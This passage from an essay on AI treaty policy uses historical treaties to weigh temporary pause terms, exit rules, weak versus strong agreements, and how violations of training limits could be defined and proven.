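Governments can also start with a voluntary text and make it binding later. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on warning other countries about releases of radioactive material. The following April, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. By September 1986, governments had used the guidelines as a starting point for a binding convention on early notification, which they adopted that month.

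The same year, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Scher and colleagues cite such confidence-building measures as a way to strengthen a treaty without amending it, though the measures are still non-binding forty years later.

Both sets of rules began as requests for information. Governments had just seen at Chernobyl how a neighbour's silence could harm them, and sending a warning takes little effort. Binding inspections of biological laboratories would have been much more intrusive, and American officials feared they would expose commercial and military secrets. The channel for reporting AI incidents could therefore become mandatory after a serious accident, but a voluntary limit on training probably wouldn't become binding, because the leading states would have to give up far more.

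Governments can also add binding limits to a treaty after signing it. Finke points out that the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries mainly to research on the ozone layer, and that binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He doubts that governments can delay limits on AI in the same way, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He would impose limits from the start and let governments decide later when to lift them.

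### When could development resume?

None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave early. A temporary halt to AI development would need both end conditions and exit rules.

Finke judges a condition for relaxing the limits mainly by whether it tracks the real danger. He also considers how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. These goals conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival doesn't show that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough. A period without AI accidents is easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

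His recommendation differs from the MIRI draft in several ways:

| | MIRI draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who can relax the limits | The coalition, unless the United States or China objects | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation |
| What should come first | Possibly years of success in making AI safe, and expert consensus on the methods | Preparation for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval |
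| Notice for withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |

Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre in that time, and members would need to be able to respond.

He expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Voters may feel the same, but the polls don't show whether they do. Several included a question about a halt until AI was safe, but none randomly varied whether the halt would ever end.

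An end date could turn a norm into a delay. Finke warns that companies confident the limits would lapse could spend the time preparing to develop AI faster. Their engineers would have little reason to see large training runs as wrong. Limits that end only when a safety condition is met needn't have this effect. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until trials show that it is safe and effective, and few people take that rule less seriously because regulators approve many drugs.

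Whaling shows that even a ban meant to be temporary can strengthen a norm. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to reassess the decision by 1990. Its scientists later developed a cautious way to calculate catch limits, but by then many members opposed commercial whaling on principle, and the limits are still zero. Whaling countries felt cheated, and Iceland left the commission in 1992, as Japan did in 2019.

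A government that knew this history might doubt that an AI pause would end even after developers had met the conditions. Under the MIRI draft, either superpower could refuse to raise the limits, and the one that was behind would gain by refusing. Finke's five-year term protects the leading superpower from this, but a government that wanted to race could apparently end the pause just by blocking agreement on what should follow. A fixed end date would therefore make it easier for a wary government to sign, but a safety condition would do more to preserve the norm.

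### Does a weak agreement delay a strong one?

A mild agreement might satisfy the public's demand for action without removing the danger. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may have done this for nuclear testing. Fear of radioactive fallout had led to street protests, which faded when the treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

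Defenders of the 1963 treaty can reply that no stronger one was available, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. The partial ban ended most of the fallout, and the same two sides agreed in 1974 to cap the size of their underground tests. It is hard to know whether continued protests would have won more.

Experiments on environmental policy provide clearer evidence that weak measures can displace strong ones. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose to enroll households in green energy plans by default. The effect largely disappeared when people learned how little the default would achieve.

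*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) found a similar effect. Modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict environmental rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 could weaken demands for AI limits in the same way.

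But a weak agreement doesn't always have this effect. The original Montreal Protocol required only a partial cut in CFCs, and its members strengthened it in 1990 and again in 1992. One difference from the test ban is that scientists could still measure the ozone hole, while moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout that had frightened people. An AI agreement that prevented hacks and other visible incidents but let companies keep training more capable models would be more like the test ban. The carbon tax experiments suggest that supporters of a stronger agreement could try to counter this effect by publicising what the weak one leaves out.

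### How could anyone prove a violation?

A vague ban gives voters and courts little to hold a government to. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a post by a lawyer, criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a rule that defines a violation by extinction can't take effect until everyone is dead. The lawyer wants exact thresholds, and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete steps towards a weapon.

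The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 had a similar weakness. Its members renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but the pact didn't define self-defence. Japan, which had signed, invaded Manchuria three years later and claimed to be defending itself. The pact, though vague, did help prosecutors at Nuremberg hold German leaders responsible after the Second World War, but punishing leaders afterwards would be no use against a disaster that left no survivors.

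MIRI's definition of superintelligence is also based on an outcome, since it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to prove the size of the training run.

Developers could obey an exact numerical limit but defeat its purpose by reaching the same capability another way. A broad ban would cover them, and the leading states might also sign a broad text sooner than a precise one.

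Judges can sometimes make a vague treaty obligation precise. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the broad rights to life and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and took the figure from climate science and non-binding targets that governments had repeatedly endorsed. A Dutch court might use a precise but voluntary limit on AI training in the same way. Such a limit would probably have much less effect in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts, or in the United States, where judges generally don't enforce such commitments until Congress writes them into law.
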